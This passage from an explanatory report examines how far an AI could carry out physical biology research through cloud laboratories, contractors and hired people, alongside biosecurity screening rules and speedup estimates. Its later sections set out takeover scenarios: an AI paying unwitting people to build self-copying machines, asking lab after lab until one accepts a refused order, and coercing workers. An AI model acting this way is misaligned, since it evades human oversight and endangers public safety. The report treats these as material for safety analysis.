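Ginkgo could provide a better measure by publishing the share of submitted protocols that pass EstiMate's feasibility check. That share would probably be too high for biology as a whole, since scientists are more likely to submit work they expect a robot to manage. Ginkgo would also have to report how many accepted protocols later finished without anyone touching the samples or equipment.

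### The best available figure for each question

| Share of | Best available figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | About a quarter of the different methods in published papers | Dates from 2017 and includes work by technicians |
| Steps | 58% of groups of steps | Applies to one set of 45 devices and leaves out movement between them |
| Whole protocols | No direct measurement | Estimates depend on how manual steps are distributed |
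| Whole research projects | No direct measurement | Papers describe only part of a project |

The figure for methods comes from SoDA, which found 387 different methods. The published counts imply that the two companies supported 96 of them. The supported share of MetaMap's 577 methods cannot have been much higher, because the list of supported methods had only 154 terms. But scientists use some methods much more than others, and the companies had chosen popular ones. They supported at least half of the methods that SoDA detected in a typical paper, though only about a third of those that MetaMap detected.

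Groth and Cox state at one point that nearly 90 per cent of the methods they found have an automated equivalent, but their own counts do not support this. They seem to have confused the share of methods that the companies supported with the share of papers that contained at least one supported method.

No commercial cloud laboratory appears to have published the share of whole protocols it can run without human hands. Someone could measure it by choosing protocols at random from recent papers, sending them to a named laboratory, and counting how many finished without anyone touching the samples or equipment. The test would have to include loading and moving the samples and repeat each protocol several times, since a machine that can do every step may still jam.

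The 2017 survey's figures of 3 per cent and under 0.05 per cent are the closest available for whole projects, because a paper usually reports several experiments. But a paper leaves out most of the failed attempts and the work of developing a method, which are probably harder to automate than the final experiments. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives examples of automation at separate stages of research, such as A-Lab's preparation and heating of powders, but these come from different laboratories and do not show that any one laboratory could take a project from start to finish.

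These figures all concern work that scientists designed for human hands, and a scientist who knows what the machines can do might design it differently. If three protocols could answer the same question, and a laboratory had an independent 30 per cent chance of being able to run each one, it would have a 66 per cent chance of being able to run at least one. An automated laboratory may therefore be able to answer more questions than its coverage of existing protocols suggests, although it may have to accept less informative measurements, as the Argonne team did when it switched to measuring colour.

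## Technicians, contract laboratories and checks on customers

An AI does not need a fully automated laboratory if it can pay people, or instruct people who want the same result. A few competent technicians could already do most of the bench work that machines cannot. People with bench skills are also much easier to find than automated laboratories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* reported that there were about 4 million biologists in 2019 and that 90 per cent of them still pipetted by hand, whereas *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that cloud laboratories are few.

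### Three ways to use other people's hands

In a cloud laboratory, the AI writes a detailed order and technicians do whatever the machines cannot. Brockmann and colleagues note that customers can often see data in nearly real time and adjust the experiment while it runs. Ireland reports that, according to Emerald's chief executive, new users need about ten experiments before ordering one becomes easier than doing it themselves. An AI that can read the whole manual first might need fewer.

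A contract research organisation needs much less instruction. In the example of the drug and the gene, the AI could ask for the lowest effective dose and leave the choice of cells, controls and instruments to the company. Contractors can use any method their staff know, and some are fast. The London DNA Foundry could build and test about 15,000 genetic designs a day in 2019, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But the AI gives up control over the details and may never learn about small choices that affected the result.

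In the third arrangement, an AI guides a person at an ordinary bench step by step, perhaps through a phone that also lets it see the work. The person could use any equipment within reach, including odd glassware that no robot can grip, and change the plan within minutes. But someone has to provide the laboratory, and the quality of the work depends on the person's skill and on how well the AI can explain.

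Prices are hard to compare because the three arrangements charge for different things. In 2022, Ireland reported that Emerald's basic academic subscription cost about $24,000 a month for three simultaneous processes. The Bulletin had earlier put the average cost of an experiment there at $25. A subscriber would have to run 960 experiments a month to pay that little for each. Transcriptic charged about half as much as a conventional contract research organisation in 2019, but it has since closed, so its prices may not have covered its costs.

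| | Technicians in a cloud laboratory | Contract research organisation | Person guided by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of methods | What the operator's software and instruments support | Whatever the staff know how to do | Whatever the person can do with the equipment available |
| Speed | Fast for standard methods, weeks or more for new ones | Slow to arrange, sometimes fast to run | Quick to start, slowed by mistakes |
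| Cost | Subscription or a fee for each method | Usually a higher fee, which includes planning | Wages and the use of a laboratory |
| Understanding of the purpose | Often little | Usually good | Depends on what the AI explains |

The last row matters for both the quality and the safety of the science, because someone who knows what an experiment is for can notice a missing control or a request that looks dangerous. A contractor's scientists need this knowledge to plan the work, but a technician in a cloud laboratory may load one plate for one customer and the next for another without knowing what either experiment is for. The Bulletin warned that a cloud laboratory does not necessarily know what experiments its customers are running. Staff can still contribute judgement without being asked, as Ginkgo's did when they diluted stock solutions that were making GPT-5's results unreliable.

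### Skills that nobody has written down

Hiring an experienced person also buys tacit knowledge, which is skill that its holder cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularised the idea, writing in his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face among thousands but cannot say exactly how, and cyclists balance without being able to state the rule they follow.

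In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed British scientists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser developed by a Canadian defence laboratory. Descriptions of the laser were available in print, but Collins reported in his 1974 paper *The TEA Set* that nobody he studied had built a working one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success.

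Some of the builders did not know which features of their lasers mattered, so any omissions were not necessarily deliberate. Certain wires had to be short, for instance, and people who closely copied a working laser could get this right without knowing why. Once someone identifies such a detail, they can write it down, and an AI can learn it from the text. Bodily skill is different, because an AI could know every published fact about pipetting and still be unable to give a beginner a steady hand.

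Collins's study is a good reason to doubt that written instructions are enough, but it covered only a few laboratories and one unreliable device. The scientists he studied also had no videos to watch and no one to ask outside working hours. Experiments are needed to find out whether an AI can make up for a missing teacher.

### The trial with 153 beginners

Concern about biological weapons has prompted much of this testing. RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* urged governments to clarify which risks from AI-assisted biology deserve most attention and what adequate testing would involve. In most public studies, people have only planned experiments on paper. The few studies that had people work at a bench were short or had no more than ten participants, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026),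 which reports a much larger bench study.

Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but nobody taught them any biology.

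The five tasks were measuring small volumes with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that scientists use to deliver genes, and measuring RNA. Together they stood in for a longer procedure that worries biosecurity experts. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

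The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three middle tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI access made no detectable difference to the main measure, but it may have helped with growing cells. If the AI had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one in the second row would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

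Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.6 (a large help). The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the team chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

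The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Experts had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the three tasks. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Tacit knowledge does not fully explain the results. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which students traditionally learn from a mentor. The team expected beginners to find it hard, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so videos may have taught some of what a mentor would. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often failed at parts of it that require no manual skill, giving people incorrect DNA sequences and recommending the wrong reagents.

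Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of that kind. The trial ended in August 2025, and its participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are several generations old as of December 2026. Forty per cent of the AI group also never uploaded a picture of their work, although participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

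The trial also tested an AI as an adviser, not as a supervisor. Participants decided what to ask and which advice to follow. An AI supervisor could plan the whole experiment, ask for a photograph after every step and stop the person before a mistake affected later steps. That might work better, but the trial did not test it.

Beginners look like a poor choice for an AI that only needs a complicated experiment done. The AI group worked roughly 11,400 hours, or about 2,850 for each person who completed the three tasks, although some of that time went on the other two tasks. Hiring more beginners could help with a simpler task. If each has a 69 per cent chance of growing the cells, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of two working independently will succeed. An experienced technician would still be the obvious person to hire, and would also be more likely to recognise a request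 that nobody should carry out.

### What operators check

Before running an experiment, operators can check the customer's identity, the materials involved, the stated purpose, and what the protocol would do.

Identity checks usually begin when a customer opens an account. Brockmann and colleagues found that cloud laboratories generally ask for personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and payment information. Transcriptic also refused to exchange samples with residential addresses. The materials being shipped matter too, partly for safety, since staff need to know what is in a parcel before they open it, and partly because governments control the export of some pathogens, toxins and chemicals.

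Assessing the purpose and the protocol requires more judgement, because a step can look harmless in a worrying project or alarming in routine vaccine research. The Bulletin therefore recommended that operators screen experiments in context, as well as checking customers, restricting access to certain substances and securing their networks. It accepted that such screening would end the privacy that cloud laboratories offered and cost them money.

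Checks on customers vary among cloud laboratories. In a 2024 commentary, Lee and Del Castello of RAND called for these laboratories to adopt standard biosecurity measures. Brockmann and colleagues, who cite that commentary, reported in 2025 that security concerns had led "at least some" operators to screen the experiments customers order. They also found it unclear how well operators could verify a customer's affiliation, or how much checking the law could reasonably require of them. Neither finding establishes what share of operators screen well, and operators may have improved since.

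A common standard should be easier to agree among a few cloud laboratories than among thousands of ordinary ones. Companies that make DNA to order have worked on screening for longer and are still some way from universal screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 that more than 80 per cent of suppliers of synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines should screen both orders and customers. It also aims for 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, because a company can have a screening policy and apply it badly.

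### The rules in late 2026

Most of the new rules apply to synthetic DNA, an ingredient of many biology experiments, and not to the experiments themselves. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that replaces a 2024 framework, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

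The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. New DNA-making machines will also have to block any job that the approved screening software has not authorised. This is a promising model for automated laboratories because the check happens before the machine starts the job.

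王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. The policy binds only recipients of federal funds, and a later administration could revise it.

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which two senators introduced in January, would require all companies selling synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines in the United States to screen orders and customers. Violators could owe up to $750,000. NTI reports that major American suppliers support legislation covering the whole market, partly because companies that screen now compete with others that avoid the expense. Scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a June open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening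 and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

Under the 2024 framework, cloud laboratories and contract research organisations counted as customers unless they made and sold DNA themselves, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Senate bill does not mention them. Screening would therefore cover the DNA they buy, but none of these measures sets out what a laboratory must check before it runs a stranger's protocol. The university laboratories in the NSF network will presumably have to follow the new policy because they receive federal money.

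Universities also have committees that review risky biological work. NIH (2026), the main US funder of medical research, requires the institutions it supports to have one if they work with modified or synthetic DNA. In August it proposed extending its rules to other biological hazards, such as naturally occurring germs that cause disease in people. These rules are also conditions of funding, so a private laboratory without NIH support can choose whether to follow them.

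Export controls can apply when a customer and a laboratory are in different countries. The Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, has discussed cloud laboratories since at least 2019. Brockmann and colleagues consider existing controls a poor fit for cloud laboratories, which deal mainly in instructions and data, because the controls work best for physical shipments. They recommend that governments contact operators directly, explain the risks and give them clearer guidance.

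### Whether logged experiments are easier to monitor

Customers of an automated laboratory leave a much better record than someone working alone at a private bench. Brockmann and colleagues point out that investigators could use these records as evidence. Operators can also read a protocol before running it, which is impossible when a scientist hasn't written it down. By this argument, moving experiments into cloud laboratories could make dangerous work easier to detect, even though it gives more people access to equipment.

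Brockmann and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone could produce weapons on a military scale in a cloud laboratory without being detected. They expect any misuse to be limited to developing and testing small amounts. Even then, anyone attempting this would face large obstacles outside the laboratory.

A log is less helpful for showing why someone ordered an experiment. In many countries, prosecutors have to prove intent to convict someone of breaking export controls, and a list of temperatures and volumes may not reveal it. A contract research organisation probably has an advantage here, because its scientists discuss the aim with the client before they start. A cloud laboratory could gain some of this advantage by having a biologist review unusual orders, but this would make the service slower and less private.

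Knowing who is responsible for an order matters more when an AI places it. Tobias and Wahab believe people can manage the safety and security risks of self-driving laboratories if they act early, protect the systems against hackers and keep a human ultimately accountable. A laboratory that accepts orders written by software therefore needs to identify the person or organisation behind the account and be able to reach them when a technician has a question.

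## What these limits mean for an AI doing physical research

An AI that has found a laboratory to take its orders still has to wait while technicians load samples, machines run and cells grow. People disagree about how much this would slow it down. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, agreed that much of the wider disagreement about AI comes from different expectations about how much it will speed up science and physical infrastructure.

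Some writers think that existing laboratories and a few hired people would already be enough for a very capable AI. Others expect its dependence on human hands to slow it down and give people a chance to notice what it is doing and refuse to help. Cotra accepts that AI depends on people today but thinks robots will probably end this dependence within a decade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts more weight on how long the experiments themselves take, since using a robot instead of a student does not make cells grow faster. These views are partly compatible because they concern different parts of the time a project takes.

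### How much faster a project could go

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a share f of a project's time goes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and an AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, a tenfold speedup.

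An AI without a body can quickly read papers, plan experiments, write code and analyse data. The slow part of research consists of handling and waiting. Handling is everything that needs hands, such as loading samples, assembling parts and clearing jams. Waiting includes the time taken by growth, reactions, deliveries and approvals. A laboratory can speed up handling by adding technicians or robots, but this doesn't make cells grow faster.

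The table is based on a hypothetical project with 40 days of thinking, 30 days of handling and 30 days of waiting, with no overlap between them.

| Change | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking goes 100 times as fast | 60.4 | 1.7 |
| Handling also goes 4 times as fast | 37.9 | 2.6 |
| Thinking and handling both go 100 times as fast | 30.7 | 3.3 |
| The same, with a third as many rounds of experiments | 10.2 | 9.8 |

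Running fewer rounds of experiments helps so much because each round avoided saves thinking, handling and waiting time. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this saving because it applies to a fixed amount of work.

The law also applies to each project separately. An AI could run a thousand projects at once, but each would need its own laboratory space and labour. A shortage of hands would limit how many projects it could run, and each project would still take at least as long as its waiting times.

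### Whether existing laboratories and hired people are enough

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how an AI far cleverer than any person could act outside a computer. It might hack into robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to help, or earn money online and buy services. Bostrom concluded that its power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that one compliant helper would probably be enough until the AI could build its own machines.

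Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose scenario Bostrom borrowed, restated the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. In his example, the AI orders proteins by email and pays someone to mix them without that person knowing who the customer is. The proteins form tiny machines, which then build better ones. Yudkowsky's case depends on the AI learning much more from each observation than people do, so that it needs very few experiments. He thinks the theoretical limits on such learning are very high.

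*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that an AI cannot learn from data that nobody has collected. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works first time, but only because other people have thoroughly studied every chip on it. Nobody has studied the parts of a wholly new kind of microscopic machine that way, so the AI would need first-rate laboratories, run by people, to test the parts, build prototypes and report how they failed. The post also argues that simulation is unlikely to replace this work, because applying the known laws of physics to a large collection of atoms takes far too much computing.

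Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this way of thinking would have led people in 2008 to call protein folding hopeless, and that AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had since proved them wrong. His reply is a fair warning against underrating prediction. But by his own account, such systems find patterns in an existing database of proteins. Scientists needed decades of experiments to fill that database, so AlphaFold is a better argument for reusing data from old experiments than for skipping new ones.

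Ordinary research requires much less than self-copying machines do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have already obtained useful proteins through other people's laboratories, so outside laboratories are clearly enough for some experiments. In both cases, the laboratory already knew how to do the work.

An AI can have trouble finding suitable people for physical work. RentAHuman is a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Futurism's *Meat Space* reports that a $40 job to collect a parcel from a San Francisco post office attracted 30 applicants, but nobody had done it two days later. This is only one job, and The Decoder described the site as probably a gimmick, so it is very little evidence. For a serious project, an AI would do better to hire a company that already does the kind of work it needs.

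### Whether dependence on people is a safeguard

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of AI-controlled robots, write that today's AI "acts on the physical world only through human hands". If so, people can refuse to carry out physical work for it. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* argues that those running a powerful AI could keep it from building advanced machines for years if they wanted to and the rest of the world cooperated a little. Researchers could use that time to study the AI and correct its faults.

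Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the strong reply that people can help with a project without understanding it, as technicians in cloud laboratories often do. If one person refuses, the AI can also ask someone else.

The protection that refusal gives depends on whether the AI needs one willing person or the help of many. If 90 per cent of laboratories would refuse a request, and each decides independently, an AI that asks ten of them has a 65 per cent chance of finding one that agrees. If a project needs 20 suppliers and contractors, and each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing something wrong, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them notices. That helps only if the person who notices can warn the others, because a single contractor who drops out is easy to replace.

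In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra imagines an AI directing unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee hopes that people would not put up with this. Cotra replies in effect that their refusal would stop an AI that needs millions of workers, but one that needs only hundreds might manage with people who are willing or whom it can coerce.

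The delay applies equally to beneficial work, such as an AI's search for a cancer drug, and most research that AI systems order will presumably be harmless or useful. Alt and colleagues themselves expect AI-controlled robots to make medicines, food and housing much cheaper.

### How long the dependence might last

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AI systems could survive and grow without any people. In the debate with Lee, she puts the chance of this within ten years at more than half. Lee puts it at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

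Their main disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects robots' hardware is adequate but the AI controlling it is poor. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. She expects general-purpose robots to develop as language models did, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training. Companies would also have a financial reason to train AI on their best workers' specialised skills.

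Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be useless to most businesses, however good its software. He also points to Starship, whose delivery robots travel along pavements. When he visited, the robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from everywhere, and he could not name any missing breakthrough that explained why.

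Manufacturing takes time even if the designs are good. Cotra estimates that companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production annually, the total would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth, ignoring robots that wore out.

Laboratory research needs far fewer robots than a whole economy does, so Lee's long timeline for self-sufficiency is compatible with a much shorter one for laboratories. His doubts about dexterity and reliability still apply to laboratories, and physical tests of laboratory robots so far mostly support them.

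Lee also expects businesses to keep pairing cheap specialised machines with people. The machine does 95 to 99 per cent of a job, and a person brings it parts and repairs it. For a laboratory that wants to go faster, this might be nearly as good as full automation. If robots did 99 per cent of the handling, one technician could support up to 100 times as much work. But the technician would have to be there at the right moment. If a run stops at 6 p.m. for a one-minute task and nobody comes until 9 a.m., the run sits idle for 15 hours.

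### Experiments that nobody can hurry

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes an AI that is better than a Nobel Prize winner in most scientific fields. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment through a computer and direct people, much as a professor directs graduate students. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks of AI, uses the same definition. His forecasts therefore assume that the AI has equipment or people to do the physical work.

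Bostrom still expects limits. Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, and experiments on animals can take months. Many have to be done in order, because each result determines what the next experiment should be. Waiting for deliveries adds up in the same way. When he was writing, some companies promised to make and deliver DNA within 72 hours, so a project that needed ten orders in succession could spend up to 30 days waiting.

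Amodei guesses that AI could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He very much doubts that it could give 100 years of progress in one, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. As a rough guide, Amdahl's law implies that a typical project could go ten times as fast only if the steps AI cannot shorten took at most 10 per cent of its original time, and 100 times as fast only if they took at most 1 per cent.

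A tenfold speedup sounds high for a field with so much waiting. Amodei argues that the most important delays were in having the idea. Scientists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial defence system that became the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes generally. A shortage of technicians doesn't explain that gap. The example is persuasive about CRISPR, but it benefits from hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s also had many curious findings that led nowhere, and separating those from the useful ones took some experimental work. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, though he did research in biology before that.

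There is a good case that Amodei is too cautious about waiting. The time an experiment takes is often fixed, but several experiments may answer the same question. Amodei accepts this, and suggests that AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. The drug that the biologist kept in a freezer for six months is another example. By a common rule of thumb, many reactions double in speed with every ten degrees of warming, so storing the drug 30 degrees warmer could show six months of decay in about three weeks. But the warmer drug might break down in some way that the frozen one never would, so someone would eventually have to check it against samples that had aged normally.

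A better idea can also shorten a test by producing a bigger effect. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect can be tested on about a quarter as many patients.

### A protein mixture and a new instrument

Two harmless projects show how much these limits depend on the kind of work. One is to find a cheaper mixture for making a protein without living cells, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo. The other is to invent an instrument that measures a chosen gene's RNA inside living cells without altering them or breaking them open. Such an instrument would be very useful to the biologist with the drug and the gene, who could follow the same cells for days.

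| | Protein mixture | New instrument |
|---|---|---|
| What an AI could order remotely | DNA, reagents and whole plates of tests | Lenses, light detectors, circuit boards and machined parts |
| What needs people | Preparing the bacterial extract, loading the machines and solving problems with reagents | Assembling and aligning the parts, tracing stray signals and changing the design at the bench |
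| What takes fixed time | Growing the bacteria and about 20 hours of incubation in each round | Growing test cells, and running the instrument for weeks to show that its readings don't drift |
| How the AI knows it is succeeding | A plate reader measures how brightly the protein glows | Someone has to work out whether a signal really comes from the RNA |

The protein project suits existing machines very well, yet it took six months. Each of its six rounds needed about 20 hours of incubation and an hour of analysis by GPT-5. If all of a round's plates could incubate together, these steps would take just over five days in total, or 3 per cent of the project's length. Growing bacteria would add some more time. The published account does not break down the rest, but much of it presumably went on preparing reagents, running plates in batches and fixing problems. In principle, a better-equipped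 laboratory could have finished many times sooner without speeding up any reaction, though it would have needed a lot of equipment because the largest round had 146 plates.

Neither the reactions nor the AI's thinking set the pace of this project. This is some evidence against Amodei's emphasis on the speed of cells and chemicals, though he is writing about biology as a whole, including work with animals. It better supports the view that laboratories and human hands are the current limit, and Cotra's view that more automation could remove that limit.

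The instrument is a different kind of problem, because no cloud laboratory lists a protocol for aligning a device that does not yet exist. The AI could simulate the optics, order the parts and hire an engineering workshop. But two lenses might sit slightly out of line, or the cells might glow faintly on their own and hide the signal. Someone at the bench would try blocking the light, swapping a cable or warming the sample, often before being able to explain why. The laser builders Harry Collins studied could visit people who had a working laser, but the first builders of a new instrument have no such people to visit. Bostrom himself suspected that an AI good only at engineering might fail because it lacked other skills, such as obtaining materials and dealing with unexpected faults.

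Suppose the instrument needs eight prototypes, built one after another. Each takes one week to design, three weeks for parts to arrive, two weeks to assemble and two weeks to test, so the project lasts 64 weeks. An AI that designed 100 times as fast would shorten this only to about 56 weeks. An AI that designed at human speed but needed half as many prototypes would finish in 32 weeks. The AI's speed is therefore most useful for thinking more about each prototype, for instance by comparing thousands of simulated designs before ordering parts.

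The AI could also order several versions at once and have different workshops build them. This takes more money and labour but reduces waiting. The approach works less well if the first prototype turns out to have a problem that all the versions share.

### How better reasoning changes the need for experiments

Yudkowsky's claim about learning from less evidence can be made partly precise. Each yes-or-no result can rule out at most half of the probability across the possible explanations. With 1,000 equally likely explanations, ten perfectly reliable results could identify the right one, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. If each result had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, even the best plan would need about 19 tests.

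Good planning can also reduce the number of experimental rounds. If the AI can design all ten tests in advance, a laboratory can run them at the same time, and the project waits for cells to grow only once. Adam did a simple version of this reasoning in the 2000s by choosing experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, as King explains.

These numbers are a best case. They hold only if the right explanation is among the 1,000 and a practical test can split the list in half, and scientists in a new field often have neither. The AI must also be able to trust the equipment, whereas the team at Argonne spent much of its effort finding out why its measurements were wrong.

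Simulation can make some experiments unnecessary. A commenter on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* points out that chemists can predict the behaviour of molecules quite well using approximate methods, which need a tiny fraction of the computation of an exact calculation. Engineers designing a computer chip study one transistor in detail and then treat it as a part with known behaviour, so they don't have to simulate every atom. But they learned much of that behaviour by measuring it. As the engineer Eric Drexler notes in a passage quoted in the comments, engineers find the strength of a particular grade of steel by looking it up in a table or pulling on a sample until it breaks, not by calculating it.

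Errors in a simulation also build up. If a design makes 100 untested assumptions and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent. Another commenter argues that a superintelligent AI would allow for this with backups and safety margins, as bridge builders do. If every assumption had an independent backup that was just as reliable, the chance of success would rise to 99 per cent. But a mistaken belief about how the material behaves would probably affect the backup too.

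An AI can also redesign an experiment to suit the machines it has. A chemist would usually make fluorescent particles of cadmium selenide in a flask and carry samples to an instrument. Tobias and Wahab describe a 2007 system that instead made them by mixing two solutions flowing through a chip. A sensor measured the glow as the liquid passed, so no one had to carry samples, and software adjusted the flow and temperature.

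People can also make equipment easier for robots to use. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Laboratories have already done much the same by replacing test tubes with standard plates.

Redesigned experiments often yield less information, so the best arrangement may be a quick test by machine followed by a careful one by hand. Suppose the careful test takes a technician two hours per sample. Testing 1,000 samples would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work. If a machine roughly ranks all 1,000 and the technician tests only the top 20, the handwork falls to 40 hours, or about a week. The project still can't run unattended, and the rough ranking may leave the best sample out of the top 20. Ginkgo's staff did something similar when they made GPT-5's best recipes by hand in larger tubes.

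This kind of planning suits an AI because it can compare many versions of a protocol against a full list of available instruments. Redesign helps less with the new instrument. The AI can choose parts that fit together easily, but it can't substitute a familiar measurement, because the aim is to measure something in a new way.

### Research and manufacture at scale

A discovery has to work only a few times, in small amounts. The 580 plates in the GPT-5 project held less than five litres of reaction mixture in total. A company that wanted to sell the protein might need thousands of litres, along with tanks, purification equipment, quality checks and people to run them. Similarly, one skilled person could keep a single prototype of the instrument working, but a customer in another country would expect it to work without that person.

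Research can therefore become much less dependent on hands while manufacturing hardly changes. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep AI systems running, including by making chips and supplying power. Lee adds that many of the tasks in a modern economy are spread across many places. If a machine in a Chilean mine can do 99 per cent of its job, someone in Chile still has to do the rest.

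Running a factory also takes knowledge that can't be learned from the research behind it. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because so many of the lost workers each knew the quirks of a particular machine. Cotra answers that AI systems might have trained on that work by then, or might do it badly at first and learn by trial and error. Both possibilities are plausible, but trial and error in a chip factory takes months and uses up expensive equipment.

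Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios avoid this problem by assuming that the AI's first invention can copy itself. One successful experiment would then lead to production on any scale without factories. Their argument depends more on this assumption than on the claim about hired hands. If the invention couldn't copy itself, an AI could invent something remarkable with one person's help and still need thousands of others to make it in quantity.

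### Facts that would favour each view

Cotra and Lee would both track the number of humanoid robots and how well they work. Cotra would also like graphs of how quickly robot hands improve, and a map of the whole process of making AI chips and power, showing which tasks people still do. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next few years, she would lengthen her forecast. Lee cares most about cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would persuade him that he was wrong, but growth in fixed machines with people beside them would not.

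For research, some of the most useful evidence would come from laboratories.

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laboratories and hired people are enough | New devices that AI designs often work first time | AI's designs need as many prototypes as people's |
| Dependence on people is a safeguard | Staff question suspicious test orders and warn other laboratories | Staff rarely notice, or the customer soon finds another supplier |
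| The dependence will be short | Robots work for months between repairs and learn new protocols quickly | Robots improve, but each new protocol still takes weeks of engineering |
| Experiments set the pace | Projects spend most of their time waiting for cells or reactions | Projects spend most of their time on preparation, queues and repairs |

Laboratories could collect the evidence for the last row fairly easily. Emerald already records when an order enters the queue, starts and finishes. If a laboratory also recorded how long technicians handled the samples and how long the customer took to decide on the next experiment, it could calculate the shares for Amdahl's law from real projects. It would need to include abandoned projects, since those that stopped because nobody could build the apparatus would otherwise be missing from the figures.
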